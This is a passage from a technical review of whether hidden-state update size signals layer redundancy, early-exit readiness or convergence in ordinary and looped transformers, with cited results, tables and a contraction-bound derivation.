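If a layer is idle, replacing its update should do no harm under any of these conditions, even when other idle layers' updates are replaced too. If similar layers share the work, replacing one layer's update should do little harm and replacing several should do more, no matter which ones are replaced. If a layer does something no other layer can do, replacing its update alone should cause errors.

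Relative update size would be a good guide to which layers can be removed if layers with small updates consistently had little or no effect on the model's output. If the model were retrained after each replacement, the remaining layers could learn to do the missing work, so the test would no longer measure how much the original model relied on the replaced layer.

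## Does a settled hidden state mean a confident prediction?

Unlike pruning, which removes a layer for every token, early exit lets a model stop after a few layers on some tokens and run all its layers on others. The model therefore needs a signal at each layer that shows whether its prediction is ready. If a small update means the model has nearly finished processing a token, the size of the latest update should be a good signal.

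Prediction saturation is the point after which the top predicted token no longer changes from layer to layer. Hidden-state saturation is the point after which consecutive states of the residual stream are nearly parallel. An exit rule based on update size assumes that the two points occur at about the same depth.

### Three exit signals in one model

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, introduced a system called CALM, which computes a confidence score after each layer and exits once the score reaches a threshold. They tried three scores:

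- The gap between the layer's two highest next-token probabilities. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give a score of 0.85, while 0.45 and 0.40 give 0.05.
- Hidden-state saturation, measured as the cosine between the current state and the previous layer's state. It rises as the rotation shrinks.
- A trained linear classifier, which reads the current state and estimates the chance that this layer's top token is also the final layer's.

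The model tested was an eight-layer T5, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Training taught every decoder layer to predict the next token, so predictions from its intermediate layers should be more meaningful than logit-lens predictions from an ordinary model.

For each score, they chose the lowest threshold that a statistical test could certify, with 95 per cent confidence, to keep the average difference from the full model's text within a tolerance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strict tolerance was 0.1 and the loose one 0.25. These are the average numbers of decoder layers used per token:

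| Signal | Summarisation, strict | Translation, strict | Question answering, strict | Summarisation, loose | Translation, loose | Question answering, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 | 2.62 | 1.76 | 1.03 |
| Hidden-state saturation | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 | 7.97 | 2.84 | 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 | 4.51 | 2.97 | 1.37 |

Hidden-state saturation saved nothing on summarisation under the strict tolerance, although there was plenty to save. An oracle that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final one needed only about 1.5 layers for summarisation, 1.3 for translation and 1.2 for question answering. (No real system can use this oracle, because it has to know the final prediction in advance.)

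The saturation score compares two layers, so the earliest possible exit is layer 2. Its better-looking average of 2.00 on question answering therefore means that practically every token exited there. The rule was acting as a two-layer decoder and no longer separated easy tokens from hard ones. Schuster and colleagues report that across the full range of thresholds, the rule often did worse than giving every token the same number of layers.

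The cosine does require less computation than the probability gap, which needs a score for every token in the vocabulary at every layer. Computing these scores more than doubled the decoder's total arithmetic on strict summarisation. Text generation was still 1.41 times as fast, partly because the next layer can start while the current layer's probabilities are being computed.

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, repeated the contest on GPT-2 XL with 100 news articles. They replaced CALM's classifier with one trained to recognise, from the state alone, whether the model has already fixed its top token. For each signal, they report the highest accuracy it reached and the speedup at that setting:

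| Signal | Accuracy on the next word | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 35.9% | 1.126 |
| Hidden-state saturation | 37.5% | 1.003 |
| Classifier for a fixed top token | 40.0% | 1.185 |

Hidden-state saturation was more accurate than the probability gap, but only because it ran almost the whole network. Its speedup of 1.003 in a 48-layer model means it skipped about one layer for every seven tokens. The experiments cover only tokens whose top prediction settles within the first 85 per cent of the layers, so even these speedups may overstate the benefit of early exit.

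### Predictions that settle before the state

An update can turn the residual stream a long way without changing the top token, as the earlier examples of output margins showed. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, measured how often this matters in practice, in a chapter first published in 2023. For each token, Bae found the earliest layer with the same top token as the final layer, then compared the two layers' states. The table also gives the quality of the text, measured by its overlap with human-written summaries, when the model always exits at that layer:

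| Model | Dataset | Cosine with final state | Equivalent angle | Quality, full model | Quality, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | SAMSum (chats) | 0.913 | 24° | 44.84 | 44.17 |
| T5-large | SAMSum (chats) | 0.809 | 36° | 48.82 | 47.58 |
| T5-small | CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.902 | 26° | 37.82 | 37.60 |
| T5-large | CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.792 | 38° | 41.15 | 40.15 |
| LongT5-base | Multi-News (news) | 0.724 | 44° | 37.62 | 29.63 |
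| LongT5-base | BIGPATENT (patents) | 0.686 | 47° | 49.68 | 44.99 |

A state can therefore give the final answer while it is still 24 to 47 degrees from its final direction. The angle was larger in the larger model on both datasets that Bae used to compare T5 models. A rule that requires the state to stop moving will keep running layers long after the top token has settled.

Some of the later movement goes into ranking the other candidates. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that after GPT-2 XL fixes its top token, it tends to fix the second-ranked token at a later layer, then the third. They interpret this as the model switching from one separate task to the next. But a GPT-2 XL with random weights also tended to fix its top four tokens in order. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Among thousands of random scores, the gap between first and second place is on average about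 twice the gap between second and third, so a small late update can reorder the lower places more easily than it can replace the top token.

Later layers also prepare information for future tokens. If a token exits at layer 5, it has no states at layer 6 and above, but later tokens that run deeper need to attend to it there. CALM copies the state from the exit layer into the layers above. This barely reduced summary quality in the small T5, which scored 38.24 with the oracle choosing the exits and 38.32 with the full model. In Bae's LongT5 test on Multi-News, quality fell by 8 points even though the exits were chosen to match the full model's top token. The length of those summaries probably explains part of the drop, because errors have more time to accumulate. Bae avoids copied states by saving up the tokens that exit early and running them through the remaining layers together when a later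 token needs the full depth.

So a hidden state that is still changing can be a sign of useful work on something other than the next token. An exit rule based on the prediction alone can't detect this work.

However, Bae's cosines compare a state with the final one, while CALM's rule compares it with the previous one. If ten layers each turn the stream by 4 degrees in the same plane, they move it by 40 degrees in total, but every consecutive cosine is 0.998. A rule with a threshold of 0.99 would exit at the first of these layers. Slow movement over many layers can therefore cause the opposite error, exiting too early.

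### Quiet layers before the answer is ready

Norm growth makes early exits of this kind more likely, because it raises the cosine between consecutive states whatever the layers compute. In the earlier example of equal updates at right angles, the cosine passes 0.95 at layer 10 and 0.98 at layer 25 for every token. A token may therefore cross the threshold only because it has reached a certain depth, whether or not its prediction is ready. *TIDE* (2026) also lets tokens leave once their states have converged. With a threshold of 0.98 on DeepSeek's 32-layer R1 Distill 8B, 5 per cent of tokens left at layer 11, but most stayed until layer 31.

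Consecutive hidden states can also be very similar while the prediction is still poor. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied LLaDA-8B, which starts from masked text and fills in the words over many passes. Consecutive states had an average cosine similarity of 0.930, and the middle layers were typically above 0.90, yet early layers could barely predict the final tokens. On ten maths problems, removing layers 15 to 18 reduced correct answers from seven to three. The sample is tiny, but the drop is large for removing four layers where consecutive states are so similar.

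*Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026) found that the best exit points in Llama 3.1 8B coincided with local peaks in the cosine distance between consecutive layers, around layers 13 to 15. The hidden state was therefore changing relatively sharply there, rather than settling. These layers may write the information that the task needs. If so, a small update before them would only show that this information has yet to be written.

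The same problem arises when a system uses settled states to end a written chain of thought early. *NEAT* (2026) tested several stopping signals on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with a DeepSeek-trained Qwen 7B. Stopping by hidden-state similarity shortened the average response from 3,743 tokens to 1,301, but accuracy fell from 92.2 to 80.6 per cent.

Hidden-state saturation makes more sense when the state is itself the output. *LEAP* (2026) applies early exit to a model that turns a sentence into a vector for comparison with other sentences. It averages the states over the sentence and exits when the cosine between this average and the one a few layers earlier reaches a threshold. Since users compare such vectors by direction, the cosine measures change in the very thing they will use. The rule can still fail if a later layer would have changed the vector, but no output matrix stands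 between the state and the result. (Looped models, which repeat one block of layers, can use similar rules.)

### How much recent models can skip

CALM's results come from a small model trained to predict at every layer. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) examined newer and larger models without such training. They compared each layer with the final one using the cosine between the hidden states, the cosine between the logits, and the overlap between the ten most likely tokens.

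None of these measures the size of a single update. Similarity to the final state depends on the combined effect of all the remaining layers, whose updates may partly cancel each other out.

Wei and colleagues then used each measure as an exit rule for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. With logit similarity, lower thresholds skipped many layers but severely reduced accuracy. Raising the threshold restored accuracy but skipped fewer layers. The hidden-state and top-ten rules preserved accuracy across the thresholds tested but skipped very few layers. A practical hidden-state rule would be less safe, because it couldn't compare the current state with the final state, which the model wouldn't have computed yet.

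They also searched for the logit threshold that skipped the most layers while costing at most five percentage points of accuracy:

| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so skipping 0.04 per cent of them saves about one layer for every 78 tokens. The drop in skipping from Llama 2 to Llama 3 supports the claim that less can be skipped in newer models, but GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newer models, allowed the most skipping of all.

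Wei and colleagues go too far in calling these figures an upper bound, because a looser test of agreement might allow more skipping. Their rule required the logits as a whole to resemble the final ones, while CALM's oracle required only the same top token. They acknowledge that further training or extra prediction heads can also improve early exit, so the contrast with CALM's oracle partly reflects how CALM's model was trained.

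Training stage also matters. In Pythia 12B, the similarity between middle and final layers fell during pretraining, leaving a long plateau of low similarity by the end. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B aligned with its final logits at a later layer than the base version did.

The paper describes high hidden-state similarity as necessary but not sufficient for early exit. In Bae's measurements, high similarity wasn't necessary just to produce the same next token, since states with a cosine similarity of 0.69 to the final state did so. Similarity may matter more when later tokens have to attend to copied states, because the two datasets with the lowest cosine similarities also had the largest losses in quality.

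### Agreement and correctness

Early-exit research uses "confidence" for two different judgements. One is whether the full model would give the same answer. The other is whether the answer is right. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia:

| Prediction at the exit | Final prediction | Do they agree? | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Saves computation |
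| Sydney | Sydney | Yes | Saves computation and leaves the error |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | Introduces an error |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Prevents an error |

In the second row, a model with low confidence in its answer should still stop, because more layers won't help. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) develops this point. An exit is calibrated if answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. But the best decision about whether to stop depends on whether deeper layers would do better, which a calibrated probability at one exit doesn't show.

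The fourth row may help explain the GPT-2 XL results. Lioubashevski and colleagues scored predictions against the actual next word. The hidden-state saturation method ran nearly every layer, so its accuracy of 37.5 per cent should be close to the full model's. Their classifier reached 40.0 per cent with fewer layers, presumably because later layers replace some correct early predictions.

Schuster and colleagues calibrated CALM for both judgements. The tolerances of 0.1 and 0.25 limited how far its text could differ from the full model's, and another pair limited how much quality it could lose, measured against human-written references. With a permitted quality loss of 0.05, summarisation needed 1.73 layers with the probability gap, 2.30 with the classifier and 5.22 with hidden-state saturation. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a summary can evidently differ from the full model's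 without being worse. Hidden-state saturation still needed about three times as many layers as the probability gap.

Exit rules based on probabilities remain common. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025), for example, uses the probability of the likeliest answer. How steady a prediction is across layers may carry related information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tracked yes-or-no answers about images in three vision-language models. The prediction switched between yes and no more often from layer to layer when the researchers added noise to an image or when the relevant object was less prominent. With less prominent objects, the prediction also tended to settle later and end with lower confidence. The study did not measure whether the hidden state itself had settled.

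### Reading correctness from inside the model

Updates might still indicate whether an answer is right, even if they are poor signals for when to exit. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) argues that they can. It averages the hidden states across a response at each layer, then measures the length of the change and the angle between neighbouring layers. It divides both by the overall change from the first layer to the last to account for differences between inputs. These measurements are meant to separate right answers from wrong ones without using the output. But in the tests by Masoomi and colleagues, a measure of this type did barely better than chance early in a response.

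Trained probes can find more information in the hidden states themselves. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a probe on the hidden states of a DeepSeek-trained Llama 8B solving maths problems. The probe could predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model wrote it, and its predictions improved as the model got closer to the answer. Some of this success may come from detecting how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) accounted for difficulty and found that, early in the reasoning, hidden states then added little when comparing answers to different questions. They still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

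In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic comparison. They define uncertainty as the spread of the model's possible predictions, which has no correct value to check against, and confidence as the model's belief that its answer is correct. They identify four places to look for uncertainty: the updates written by individual attention heads and MLPs, the hidden state, the next-token probabilities, and the meanings of several sampled answers.

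Each place determines the next, so in principle the updates contain all the information in the other three. But every step loses some information. For example, many sets of updates have the same sum, and the final normalisation discards the state's length.

To see how much of this information is usable, Liang and colleagues trained probes to predict correctness. They started with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and added the other sources one at a time. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

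| Information available to the probe | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | PopQA (factual questions) | MMLU (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Also next-token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Also hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Also component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

Hidden states helped somewhat on the first two datasets. Adding the updates changed the score by only -0.005 to 0.009 across three models and three datasets. The probes received more information about the updates than their sizes, so size alone is unlikely to add much information about correctness once the hidden state is known. A different probe might extract more, though, and the score from the sampled answers was already high.

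Liang and colleagues found that hidden states had the greatest advantage over token probabilities on confident errors, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Sampling more answers reveals no disagreement in these cases, and the token probabilities may be high too. An exit rule that stops when probabilities are high would also stop early on these errors, which is harmless if the full model would make them anyway.

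*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) reports a larger advantage for looking across layers. A score based on how the correct next token's rank changes through Qwen3-0.6B predicted whether the model was correct better than the final probability did, at 0.815 against 0.778. But computing this score requires knowing the correct token in advance. Even with that information, the score did much worse than the final probability when that probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, at 0.601 against 0.837. A fair test would follow the model's own top token instead.

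## Does a shrinking update show convergence in models that repeat a block?

A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run for more or fewer loops depending on the input. An update here is the change in the state over one whole loop. Its size can be more informative than in an ordinary transformer because, under one condition, the size of the next update puts an upper limit on the distance between the current state and the one the model is converging to.

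Most of the experiments use one of two open models. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats a block of four layers, 32 times on average during training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, which repeats its entire stack of 24 or 48 layers up to four times.

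### The contraction bound

Write F for one pass through the block and h(t) for the state after t loops, so that h(t+1) = F(h(t)). A fixed point h* is a state that the block leaves unchanged. The block is a contraction if there is a factor k below 1 such that, for any two states a and b,

```
‖F(a) - F(b)‖ ≤ k‖a - b‖
```

A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and looping leads to it from any starting state. To bound the remaining distance, go from h(t) to h* by way of h(t+1):

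```
‖h(t) - h*‖ ≤ ‖h(t) - h(t+1)‖ + ‖h(t+1) - h*‖
            ≤ ‖h(t+1) - h(t)‖ + k‖h(t) - h*‖
```

The second line holds because one pass of the block turns h(t) into h(t+1) and leaves h* where it is. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 - k gives

```
‖h(t) - h*‖ ≤ ‖h(t+1) - h(t)‖ / (1 - k)
```

How much this guarantees depends on k:

| Factor k | Greatest possible distance, in multiples of the next update | Loops that guarantee a hundredfold reduction in distance |
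|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |

In practice nobody knows k, and the updates can make it look too small. Suppose a state is 10 units from its fixed point in one direction and 1 unit away in another. Each loop halves the first distance but reduces the second by only 1 per cent. The first update has length 5, and the next few shrink by about half each time, so k appears to be 0.5 when it is actually 0.99. After ten loops the next update has length of about 0.01, nearly 500 times less than the first, but the state is still about 0.9 units from its fixed point, roughly 88 times the length of that update.

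Ordinary transformers don't have even this guarantee, because the derivation needs the same F at every step. If layers 20 and 21 were both contractions, they would still have different fixed points, and a small update at layer 20 would show only that the state was near layer 20's fixed point. Massive activations are an extreme case of small updates without convergence, since the first token's state can pass through many layers of tiny relative updates before one huge update.

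### Which looped models settle

Repeating a block doesn't make it a contraction. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 maths problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama model settled quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

The three models that settled use input injection, which feeds the embedded input back into the block at every loop. If we leave out attention and the MLPs, the update in such a model is h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e, where e is the embedded input and A and B are matrices. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so differences between states persist. In three converted models, Blayney and colleagues found that repeated multiplication by A eventually shrinks a vector by a factor of 0.45 to 0.52 per loop. This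 result is encouraging, but the factor isn't the k in the bound, which would have to include attention and the MLPs.

Norm growth can also look like convergence, as it does in ordinary transformers, because it raises the cosine between states. Blayney and colleagues saw this in randomly initialised pre-norm looped models without injection. A threshold on relative update size has the same weakness. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its relative updates stay below 2 per cent. A state that started at zero and added the same vector at every loop would meet this criterion after about 50 loops, although it would never converge. Huginn rescales its state after each loop, so it can't meet the criterion this way.

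Huang and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't depend on update size. Normally, a token at its third loop attends to the third-loop states of earlier tokens. If those earlier tokens have converged, their final states should work just as well at every loop. Using the final states throughout barely changes Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's accuracy collapses. The substitution cut accuracy from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent in a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues always trained with five loops.

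They also found that tokens in Huginn converge at different depths, sometimes before the earlier tokens they attend to. While those earlier tokens are still changing, a small update at one token is little guarantee that it has converged, because the bound applies to the states of all tokens together.

### Rules for leaving the loop

Geiping and colleagues stop repeating the block when the KL divergence between the predictions of two successive loops falls below 0.0005, which is roughly a change from 50–50 to 51.6–48.4. Huginn needed no extra training for this rule. It scored 5.56 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, with early exits and 5.63 without. The standard error was about 0.39, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss of quality.

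Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, proposed a rule that avoids computing a prediction at every loop. It uses the difference between successive updates, which they call acceleration:

```
a(t) = ‖[h(t+1) - h(t)] - [h(t) - h(t-1)]‖
```

The model exits once a(t) has been below a threshold twice in a row. This "two-hit" check prevents a single chance dip from ending the loop.

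On a 12-layer model of GPT-2's size with three separately looped parts, raising the rule's threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and barely changed perplexity. The KL rule also preserved quality but was slower. A rule based on the size of the latest update reduced quality at thresholds above 0.001, and did so sharply at 0.01.

Measuring acceleration may not have caused the improvement. In later checkpoints, successive updates had a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.65. If two updates are equally long, their difference is then between 0.84 and 1.0 times as long as either one, so the two rules measure nearly the same length. Pappone and colleagues describe the two-hit check only for their own rule, and the extra loop it requires may explain some of the benefit. Adding the check to the update-size rule would show how much of the benefit comes from the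 check.

Ouro learns when to exit. After each loop, a small gate uses the state to compute λ, the probability that the token exits now if it hasn't already. The model combines these values into a cumulative probability and exits when that probability reaches a chosen threshold. If λ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three loops, the cumulative probability is 0.1, 0.55 and 0.91. The model would therefore exit after the second loop with a threshold of 0.5 and after the third with a threshold of 0.9.

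The developers first trained the gate together with the model, with a penalty that favours spreading exits evenly over the loops. They then froze the model and trained the gate on how much the latest loop had reduced the loss. With I for that reduction and σ for the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the target probability of continuing is

```
σ(50 × (I - 0.005))
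```

A reduction of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, and no reduction gives 0.44. A gate that matched its targets perfectly would therefore still let a token continue 44 per cent of the time when continuing had no benefit.

### Constant drift

The acceleration rule fails completely if every loop adds the same vector v:

```
h(t+1) = h(t) + v
```

Successive updates are equal, so a(t) is always zero. The two-hit check passes at the first opportunity, although the state keeps moving as long as the loop runs. Two states that both move by v stay the same distance apart, so k is 1 and the contraction bound gives no limit. A rule based on absolute update size would correctly keep the loop running if v were longer than the rule's threshold.

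The drift can change the answer. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only possible next tokens, the logit for "cat" is 0.95 higher, and each loop reduces that lead by 0.1. After ten loops "dog" is ahead, but the acceleration rule would have stopped the model much earlier, when it still predicted "cat". The KL divergence between successive predictions starts at about 0.001, so Geiping and colleagues' rule would let the model continue. If the lead fell by only 0.05 per loop, the divergence would start at about 0.00025, and their rule would also stop the model too early.

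Something like this occurs in a real model, Huginn. Geiping and colleagues found that most of its tokens converge, but some become "sliders", which drift in a single direction. One was the word "wrong" in a question about whether an act was wrong. They suggest that the model could use this drift to count loops. The states of other tokens keep circling in orbits, so neither the updates nor the differences between them need shrink to zero. Pappone and colleagues tested their rule on a model whose updates shrink within five to ten loops, so their results don't show how the rule handles sliders or orbits.

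Even in a contraction, acceleration gives a looser bound on the distance to the fixed point than update size does. Applying the triangle argument twice bounds that distance by a(t)/(1 - k)², which is four times the acceleration when k is 0.5 and 10,000 times when k is 0.99. Requiring both the update and the acceleration to be small would rule out fast drift with almost no extra computation.

### Adaptive halting against a fixed number of loops

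Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, compared exit rules on Ouro 1.4B, using 4,750 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. Each rule made one decision per question. On separate data, Pagadala chose the settings that saved the most loops while keeping the estimated loss of accuracy, and a statistical upper limit on it, within one percentage point. These are the average savings on the test questions:

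| Rule | Loops saved |
|---|---|
| Same number of loops for every question in a benchmark | 8.3% |
| Length of the latest update | 14.9% |
| Cosine between successive states | 17.4% |
| Ouro's exit gate | 18.6% |
| KL divergence between successive answers | 23.8% |
| Trained probe | 23.9% |

Stopping based on update size worked better than running a fixed number of loops but worse than the other adaptive rules, which is consistent with its poor results in CALM. The probe, a classifier trained to predict whether the answer would change again, did no better than the untrained KL rule. On Social IQa, a benchmark that Pagadala had not used to develop the rules, the probe stopped after two loops on 1,785 of 1,930 questions, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

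The ranking also depends on how strict the accuracy limit is. When Pagadala dropped the statistical upper limit, the gate saved more than the probe (35.9 against 33.7 per cent), but the chosen settings lost more than one point in five of six cases.

Part of the advantage over a fixed number of loops may come from flexibility alone. A fixed rule for Ouro can save only whole loops, so it saved 25 per cent on one benchmark and nothing on the other two. Suppose stopping every question after three loops would lower the score by 1.5 points, which is more than the limit allows. Stopping a random half of the questions there would stay within the limit, lowering the score by about 0.75 points and saving 12.5 per cent.

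*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* made this comparison by keeping the number of questions at each depth the same but assigning the questions at random. Neither Ouro's gate nor a trained probe was reliably better than random assignment, but with only 50 test questions, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Pagadala's results suggest that it does matter somewhat which questions get which depth, because the gate could also use different depths for different questions and still saved less than the KL rule.

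Needing fewer loops doesn't automatically save time. Pagadala calculated the savings from runs that completed all four loops, and *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Ouro's released code runs every loop even when it returns the prediction from an earlier one. Tokens that need different numbers of loops are also hard to process together. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) presents a scheduler that regroups tokens between loops and achieved up to 99 per cent of the estimated maximum speedup on Ouro.

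### Converged and correct

Convergence shows that more loops won't change the state, so it can justify stopping, but whether the state encodes the right answer depends on what the model has learned. For example, a block that halves its state at every loop is a contraction with a k of 0.5, but it takes every input to the same zero vector. Huginn converges on most tokens, yet with 32 loops it answered at most 42 per cent of GSM8K problems correctly.

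Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained 64 small looped models that all solved their training tasks perfectly, but whose accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. In the 50 models with enough solved examples to test, skipping one loop never made a correct answer wrong, whether or not the model was accurate on longer inputs. Near a fixed point, the last loops do almost nothing in both kinds of model, so small late updates don't show whether a model is accurate on longer inputs.

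A model can also reach a correct prediction and then lose it as the block keeps repeating. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave other models a sequence of rearrangements of four objects and asked for the combined result at every position. For sequences of 32, one group of models got 38 per cent of positions right after four loops and 97 per cent after 16, but only 78 per cent after 48.

Blayney and colleagues tested whether stability prevents such losses. They trained small Parcae models with up to 16 loops and fixed the factor that scales the old state in each loop. Perplexity stayed steady far beyond 16 loops when the factor was 0.25, but when it was 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose. Convergence therefore lets a model run extra loops without raising perplexity, though it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

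### Harder inputs and the number of loops

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, used arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, so they knew which inputs were harder. Their model could run six loops. On expressions with more operations, its predictions stayed uncertain for longer and its states settled more slowly.

Update size was still a poor signal for when to stop, because the state kept changing well after the answer was ready. A rule based on the probability of the top answer stopped after 1.26 loops on average, with 100 per cent accuracy. A rule based on update size averaged 5.80 loops, scored 99.5 per cent and took longer than running all six loops without checking.

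In ordinary text, the number of loops follows difficulty less closely. Under the KL rule, Huginn took on average 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. That may reflect how many reasonable continuations an answer has rather than how much reasoning it needs. The number of loops that improve accuracy also depends on the prompt. On a set of science questions, Huginn's accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, and after about 32 loops when it had 25 to 50.

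The number of loops is most clearly linked to the work required in the rearrangement task, where models extend the correct part of the answer by a roughly constant number of positions per loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that training determines this rate. Models trained with one loop per position solved one position per loop, while those trained with half or a quarter as many loops solved two or four. The same 32-step sequence can therefore take 32, 16 or 8 loops, so the number of loops can't measure an input's difficulty unless we also know how the model was trained.

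## Do harder examples use more layers, and do their updates show it?

An ordinary transformer might rely on more of its layers when an input is hard, although it can't repeat any of them. If it does, and if the size of an update reflects how much a layer computes, hard inputs should produce larger updates than easy ones in the layers that only the hard inputs need. Testing this requires inputs that differ in how many sequential steps they need.

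### Why some tasks need depth

A layer can use only what earlier layers have written, so a chain of dependent steps has to be computed in successive layers. One of Curth and colleagues' family stories has five links: Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. The model must work out how Juan is related to Kenneth. Going link by link takes four steps, which establish in turn that Gregory is Kenneth's son and that Jim, Adrian and Juan are Kenneth's grandsons.

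A model could also combine the links in pairs. In the first round, it could combine "wife" and "son" into "son" and, separately, "son" and "brother" into "son". A second round would combine those two results into "grandson", and a third would add the remaining "brother". Pairing takes one round for two links and four rounds for ten.

This story can be solved by counting, without pairing. Two links go down a generation, three stay level, and Juan is male, so he must be a grandson. Attention can do this counting in a single layer. Counting fails when the order of the links matters. For example, a father's brother is an uncle, but a brother's father is a father.

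*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) states that, in general, depth helps only when the information one layer retrieves changes what the next layer retrieves. In a story about family relations, the model can retrieve every relation at once, and it needs sequential steps only to combine them.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, work out how much depth such problems need. They study regular languages, which are problems that a reader can solve by going through a sequence once while remembering one of a fixed number of states. Following a chain of family relations is roughly a problem of this kind, with the current relation as the state. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hardest of these problems at every length. But depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the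 length n. One of their constructions uses

```
layers = 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5
```

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, this covers sequences of up to 64 items. (They give 107, which leaves out the rounding.) They also show that 32 layers are enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of 128. That construction needs n³ blank tokens in the input, however, or about two million for 128 points.

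Trained models follow the logarithmic rule closely. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track repeated rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence each depth could handle with at least 95 per cent accuracy. Each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers. On their fitted line, going from 12 to 24 layers raises the limit from about 55 rearrangements to about 313. Doubling the width instead adds only about seven rearrangements.

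Models also learn the pairing method on their own. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the same kind of task and used probes to find where the right answer first appears. Deeper layers solved exponentially longer sequences, as expected if the models use pairing, and they found no sign of step-by-step tracking. Some models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used pairing for the rest.

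So a model needs fewer serial steps than there are hops. If it uses pairing, a ten-hop story takes three more rounds than a two-hop story, and that difference would be easy to miss in a model with dozens of layers.

Pairing links is much harder when they are facts stored in the model's weights. A model that combined "the teacher of the instructor of" before knowing whose instructor is meant would need the combined answer for every possible person. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained separate 12-layer GPT-2 models for two, three and four hops on a mix of invented facts about 500 people and questions about them. In the four-hop model, changing the first person in the chain mattered most in the first layer, the second person in layers 2 and 3, and later people in still deeper layers, so the hops in this model take place in successive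 layers. But it needed 100 times as many training questions as the two-hop model.

Yao and colleagues also prove that the required depth grows in proportion to the number of hops k for some sets of relations, provided that attention doesn't depend on which person the question names. With p bits of precision, width d and H attention heads, the number of layers must be at least

```
k / (8 × p × d × H)
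```

For a model of this size using 16-bit numbers, that is one layer per 1.2 million hops. The theorem is about how depth grows in the limit and gives almost no information about four hops, so the layer-by-layer measurements are better evidence.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems shift a model's work towards later layers. For each layer l, they measured an importance e(l), based on how much skipping the layer changes later layers' updates, or the output probabilities, at later tokens. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

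```
d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)
```

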